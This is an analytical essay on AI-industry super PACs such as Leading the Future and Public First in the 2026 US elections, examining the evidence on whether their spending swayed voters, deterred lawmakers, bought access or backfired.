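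As in the Bores race, the networks' influence is hard to measure mainly because they chose candidates who were likely to win, who already agreed with them, or whom they wanted to punish. Goodliffe and Herrnson's *The Impact of Organizational Characteristics on Super PAC Spending in Congressional Elections* found that super PACs differ in surprisingly many ways. A study that pooled them all would combine a network that raises its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats with one that spends whatever it takes to defend a single ally.

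A researcher could compare each race's result with a forecast made before the networks spent anything. Suppose ten Republicans with Leading the Future's support finished an average of seven points below their forecasts, and ten similar Republicans without it finished eight points below theirs. The researcher would attribute an eight-point loss in both groups to the national swing, and the one-point difference between them to the money. A count of wins might not show that difference, because all 20 could have lost.

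Even this comparison would be imprecise with so few races. Results often differ from forecasts by five points for local reasons. With five races in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points (1.96 × 5 × √(1/5 + 1/5)), far more than any likely effect of advertising. A researcher would need nearly 200 races in each group to reduce the margin to one point. The two AI networks together entered about 60, and few of those were close.

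Comparing places within a single race is more promising. In South Carolina, for example, researchers could compare neighbouring counties in different television markets to see whether Graham did better where the super PAC networks bought more advertising. The super PACs' filings give the amounts and dates of spending but not the counties that saw each advertisement, so researchers would also need television stations' records.

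The networks could get a clearer answer themselves by running no advertisements in a few randomly chosen markets, as Perry's campaign did. But they have little reason to publish the result, because a finding of no effect would upset their donors and make their threats less frightening to members of Congress.

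## Whether the money changed the debate and what lawmakers do

A super PAC can get what it wants from a legislature without changing any election result. Lawmakers may drop a bill for fear of becoming the next target, or respond to donors sooner than to strangers. Advertising may also change voters' views of a policy. Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits each of these effects, but most of it has another plausible explanation. The clearest effect of Leading the Future's spending was to draw money to its opponents.

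### Fear of becoming a target

Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer saw the network as a deterrent from the start, writing in August 2025 that it aimed to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". Stan likewise describes the industry's super PACs as trying to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules.

Deterrence is hard to observe because a bill that nobody writes leaves no record. If 50 state legislators considered a strict AI bill and ten gave up the idea after reading about the campaign against Alex Bores, the public would see 40 new bills. That could still be more than the year before if interest in AI were growing. Cases in which lawmakers softened a measure or went ahead under pressure are easier to observe.

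| Date | What lawmakers did | Other influences on them |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, New York | Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes to it | President Trump's order against state AI laws, eight days earlier |
| December 2025, Congress | Leaders left preemption out of the defence bill | Opposition in both parties |
| Early 2026, Utah | Doug Fiefia refused to drop his AI transparency bill | The White House had pressed him to drop it |
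| May 2026, Colorado | The legislature replaced its AI law with a weaker one | Lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department |
| September 2026, Congress | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sought support for a "kill switch" bill | A summer of AI security incidents |

New York comes closest to showing that election spending can deter lawmakers. Leading the Future named Bores as its target in November 2025, and a month later Hochul signed a version of his bill that the network could accept. But the network was attacking Bores, not Hochul, and governors had been softening or blocking safety bills before it existed. Gavin Newsom, for example, vetoed California's SB 1047 almost a year before the network launched. The lawsuits are also a simpler explanation for Colorado's retreat.

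Fiefia's case shows that a legislator can withstand pressure, though the pressure came from the White House, not a super PAC. He made the industry's money an issue in his campaign, according to Axios, and promised to keep working on AI policy in the state Senate. Micah Lasher is a better test because the network spent $8.2 million against his main rival. By October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, but he was about to win a safe seat, so he had less to fear than a member facing close elections.

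The threat also became less believable over time. By Citation Needed's count, the network's super PACs spent money on 50 candidates and opposed only one of them, Bores. They did not campaign against Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, or Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's original law. A lawmaker considering sponsoring a similar bill could reasonably conclude that the super PACs were unlikely to attack.

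Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored a "kill switch" bill with Lieu that goes much further than the RAISE Act. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future still spent $200,000 supporting him. The network may have wanted a friend in a safe seat whatever he thought about AI, but supporting some sponsors of strict bills weakens the warning to other lawmakers.

Meanwhile, the other side was making it less risky for candidates to become a target. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. Bores had claimed in June that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in close races to avoid the subject of AI. But by late October, Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) described general-election candidates who tried to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety. Any fear that had kept candidates quiet in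 the spring was no longer silencing many of them by autumn.

Crypto's experience suggests that a threat of this kind can fade quickly. White argues that much of the super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the November results reduced that fear. After Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake boasted that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". Two years later Brown won despite $64 million of crypto money.

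Researchers could test whether super PACs deter lawmakers from sponsoring strict AI bills by comparing retiring members with similar members who are running again. A super PAC cannot threaten a retiring member's re-election. Suppose 12% of retiring members sponsor such bills, compared with 6% of those running again. Fear might explain the gap, but so might the retirees' age or experience. The evidence would be stronger if the gap appeared only after August 2025, when Leading the Future launched.

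### Safe seats and grateful winners

Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Sledge suggested to The Intercept that the goal may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", and pointed out that members who can stop regulation are sometimes as useful as members who can pass laws. Blocking a bill takes fewer people than passing one, since a committee chair can decline to hold a hearing and 41 senators can prevent a vote on most bills.

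*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC article reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes AI executives and companies as betting that their spending would let them influence bills in Congress. The two biggest AI political networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June.

Safe seats are useful for studying whether a network's spending influences the lawmakers it supports. In a close race, the spending may change policy by helping a sympathetic candidate beat an unsympathetic one. In a safe seat, the same candidate would have won anyway, so the money can only affect policy by changing what the winner does in office. The winner may be grateful, hope for more help, or have noticed how much the network could spend against him next time.

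The networks probably supported candidates who already agreed with them, so comparing those candidates' votes with other members' could overstate the effect of the money. Suppose that in 2027 the safe-seat winners whom Leading the Future supported side with the industry on 70% of AI votes, and other members of their parties do so on 50%. If the supported group's earlier votes and campaign statements already suggested a rate of 68%, the money can explain only about two points of the 20-point gap.

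The same difficulty arises on the other side with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First spent $1.6 million supporting. In June 2026 the House Democrats' AI commission, which she helped lead, rejected a preemption draft that Public First's allies also opposed. Gratitude could have influenced her, but most of the commission's members had received no such help from the network, and she may have held the same view all along.

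Most of the newly elected members will not take office until January 2027, so there is little to measure yet. A super PAC's spending may decide whether a new officeholder supports a bill that the PAC's corporate backers oppose, but research gives only partial support for this. Campaign Legal Center treats the effect as established.

### What research finds about access and votes

The best evidence that donations buy access comes from an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members who had given money to campaigns. It told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

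Chance decided which offices knew about the donations, so the difference is hard to explain in any other way. But the visitors were fairly ordinary people who would otherwise have struggled to meet anyone important, whereas the chief executive of OpenAI can get such meetings easily. Chalfant (2026) wrote in *AI titans influencing regulation* that technology executives had become "fixtures on Capitol Hill" by April 2026.

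In June, Sam Altman met Trump administration officials, congressional leaders of both parties and Senator Bernie Sanders, Fortune (2026) reported. Sanders used the meeting to object to the industry's election spending, so he clearly did not agree to it as a favour in return for that spending. The heads of the largest companies probably gain little extra access from a super PAC, because their importance already gets them meetings. A super PAC may matter more to an investor in small AI firms whom few lawmakers would recognise.

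Getting a meeting with a lawmaker also doesn't guarantee a vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and congressional votes in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three-quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes away from what donors wanted. In their own analysis, votes depended almost entirely on legislators' own beliefs, parties and voters.

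Studies of donations can find a false effect if they ignore what lawmakers already believed. For example, an oil company may give to lawmakers who already favour drilling, and they then vote for it. Comparing them with lawmakers who received nothing makes the donations look powerful, but comparing each lawmaker's votes before and after the donation would often show no change.

These findings don't transfer perfectly to the AI networks. The review appeared seven years before super PACs existed, and the donations it covered were mostly a few thousand dollars rather than a million. It also looked at recorded votes, whereas a lobbyist with good access may care more about how staff draft a bill. For example, California law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. If a congressional committee copied that law but raised the figure to $5 billion, several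 companies might escape those duties, and no member would have cast a recorded vote on the change.

Money can therefore affect access and votes differently. A member who would never vote against a popular safety bill may still let a supporter's lawyer suggest a narrower definition in it. Researchers studying the AI money's influence should compare successive drafts of the bills Congress considers in 2027, as well as the votes on them.

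### Why the advertisements avoided AI

The two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but Curi found that their television and online advertisements "largely avoided" AI. This makes sense for groups whose immediate aim is to win a race.

In Navigator's October 2026 survey, 61% of respondents ranked inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues, and 21% ranked AI among theirs. If an advertisement won over one in 20 of the people who ranked its subject that highly, then in a race with 100,000 voters, an advertisement about prices would win 3,050 votes and one about AI would win 1,050. In December 2025, shortly before the primaries began, AI's share was 7%, so the AI advertisement would have won only 350.

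Leading the Future had another reason to avoid mentioning AI. Most Americans want more regulation, so reminding voters that a candidate favoured light rules could have lost more votes than it gained. Public First's position is more popular, but it still had reason to prefer other subjects. It had promised to protect candidates who supported safeguards, and those candidates could vote for an AI bill even if they won because of an advertisement about health care.

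The approach has two drawbacks for both networks. Voters who chose a candidate for opposing or supporting Trump were not voting on AI, so a member of Congress who won partly because of such advertisements has not learned what constituents think of preemption. The candidate advertisements also could not have changed many minds about regulation, since they rarely mentioned it.

Leading the Future left the public argument about AI to its nonprofit, Build American AI. The nonprofit's issue advertisements have to discuss AI policy, unlike the candidate advertisements, and they can run when Congress is about to make a decision, even if no election is near. They suit the network's goal of a national framework better than attacking a candidate over immigration does, but they have to persuade people who start out sceptical about AI.

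Disclosed spending suggests that the campaign put less money into persuading the public than into elections. The lead committee's filings for 2025 show $500,000 going to the nonprofit Build American AI, a small fraction of what the super PACs spent on candidates, though the nonprofit may have had other donors. Public support for regulation did not fall. It might have been higher without the campaign, but nobody has shown that.

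Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, by contrast, made AI the subject of their advertisements. They had an easier task than Build American AI, because they only had to remind voters of what most already believed.

### Whether the spending helped its opponents

Many of the industry's critics think its money backfired. Bores told The Intercept that it had drawn more attention to AI, Bot Mutiny reports. Axios also concluded in June that industry-backed groups had made the technology more visible to voters. Both claims are plausible, but they don't separate the effect on voters from the effect on donors and activists, for which the evidence is much stronger.

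The timing does not fit well with the spending having a large effect on voters. Most of the rise in the priority voters gave AI came after August 2026, long after the Manhattan primary and after the network had cut its spending.

The network's advertisements rarely mentioned AI, so any effect on the debate had to come from news coverage of the spending. That coverage mostly reaches people who already follow politics. It was intense in Manhattan, and Bores may have gained from it, but a voter in Nebraska may never have heard of Leading the Future.

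A poll by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group linked to Guardrails Alliance, seems to show a much bigger backlash. The group surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres.

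The group campaigns against AI money, so it had an interest in this result. As Landymore describes the question, it also refers to something illegal, because super PACs may not give to candidates. More importantly, the question gave respondents no basis for choosing other than the money. If a quarter of voters really switched parties over AI, a candidate facing a 60–40 defeat could win comfortably by giving one speech on the issue, which seems implausible. The poll is reasonable evidence that AI money has a bad reputation, but it provides little evidence of how many votes candidates lose because of it.

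The effect on donors is easier to document. Public First formed to counter Leading the Future, donors such as Michael Cohen gave in response to the industry's spending, and OpenAI employees pooled money for a rival super PAC. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations in October. By Gage's count, groups that favoured safeguards or opposed the industry eventually outspent those favouring light rules.

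Some of this money would have entered politics anyway. Anthropic was already supporting state safety laws, and the incidents of 2026 would have alarmed donors even if Leading the Future had never existed. But the rival network's founders and at least some of its donors named the industry's campaign as their reason for acting, so this is the best-supported part of the claim that the campaign backfired.

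The networks' retreat from close races is weaker evidence. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". If, as this suggests, the industry withdrew because people disliked AI and data centres, it would have faced much the same hostility even if it had spent nothing on Bores.

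### What the donors concluded before November

Leading the Future's first serious trouble came from its donors' colleagues. On 1 June 2026, three weeks before the vote in Manhattan, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company acknowledged that a growing number of outside groups were working on AI policy and wrote that no single company or organisation should shape the technology's future. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal messages, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview that day.

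Greg Brockman's decision not to give a second $25 million became widely known at the end of September. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) described it as a retreat from a $50 million promise after intense backlash. Ron Conway's regret became public in October. Both donors withdrew before the November results were known. Their withdrawal shows that election spending can damage a donor's standing with employees and political allies, whether or not it sways voters.

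Altman went further in an October interview with Politico, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In ИноСМИ's Russian translation of the interview, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he said he understood why people viewed AI so negatively and did not think that putting money into politics would improve their opinion. He argued that the industry had to address the problems that really worried people, and that many of its members did not understand this.

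His remark was therefore mainly about public opinion. Money might still frighten a state legislator or win a meeting, and a donor who cares only about the wording of a bill might think the spending worked well enough. Altman also had reasons to distance himself from Leading the Future, since Brockman's gifts had angered OpenAI's staff and the company's lobbyists were increasingly supporting new safety requirements. Still, the surveys support his point about public opinion. By October 2026, after a year of heavy industry spending, the public was no more favourable to light rules than before.

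### After the vote, and plans for 2028

Supporters of stronger safeguards quickly claimed victory. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry. Two days after the election, Michael Kleinman, who leads American policy work at the Future of Life Institute, made a broader claim in the title of *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). But the institute campaigns for that movement, and the Democrats' victory had many causes besides AI.

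In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) did not think AI had decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But he thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely because Democrats had won control of Congress. If he is right, supporters of safeguards may gain more from an election about prices and President Trump than from anything their own super PACs did.

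Stan reports that Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, which is still enough to matter. Bot Mutiny, summarising an analysis by The Intercept, says the network had $34 million shortly before the vote. Candidate spending alone doesn't explain the difference, because the network spent only about $2.6 million on the general election in the last week, bringing its total from $7.4 million on 26 October to about $10 million. The $20 million figure may leave out some of the network's committees, or the network may have had other large costs.

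Even $20 million would pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, with more than $3 million left over. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and one more gift of that size would more than double the fund. The fund's size therefore matters less for 2028 than whether its remaining donors still want to give more.

Before the election, Hashim guessed that Leading the Future would regroup around a "much more partisan" plan for 2028. That would fit the network's loss of donors like Conway, a prominent Democratic donor, because without them it has less reason to divide its money evenly between the parties. A mainly Republican group would avoid arguments among its donors about supporting Trump's allies. But it would have fewer friends among Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, when members start work on the bills the industry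 most wants to influence.

Public First's nonprofit reported raising more than $80 million by the end of June and received another $20 million from Anthropic in July, while its super PACs spent $23.3 million on the elections. The group could have a large reserve for 2028, but Anthropic's $40 million cannot pay for campaigning, and the nonprofit does not publish how much of the rest it has already spent. A lawmaker deciding in 2027 whether to sponsor a strict bill will have to judge how much the network could still spend to protect them.
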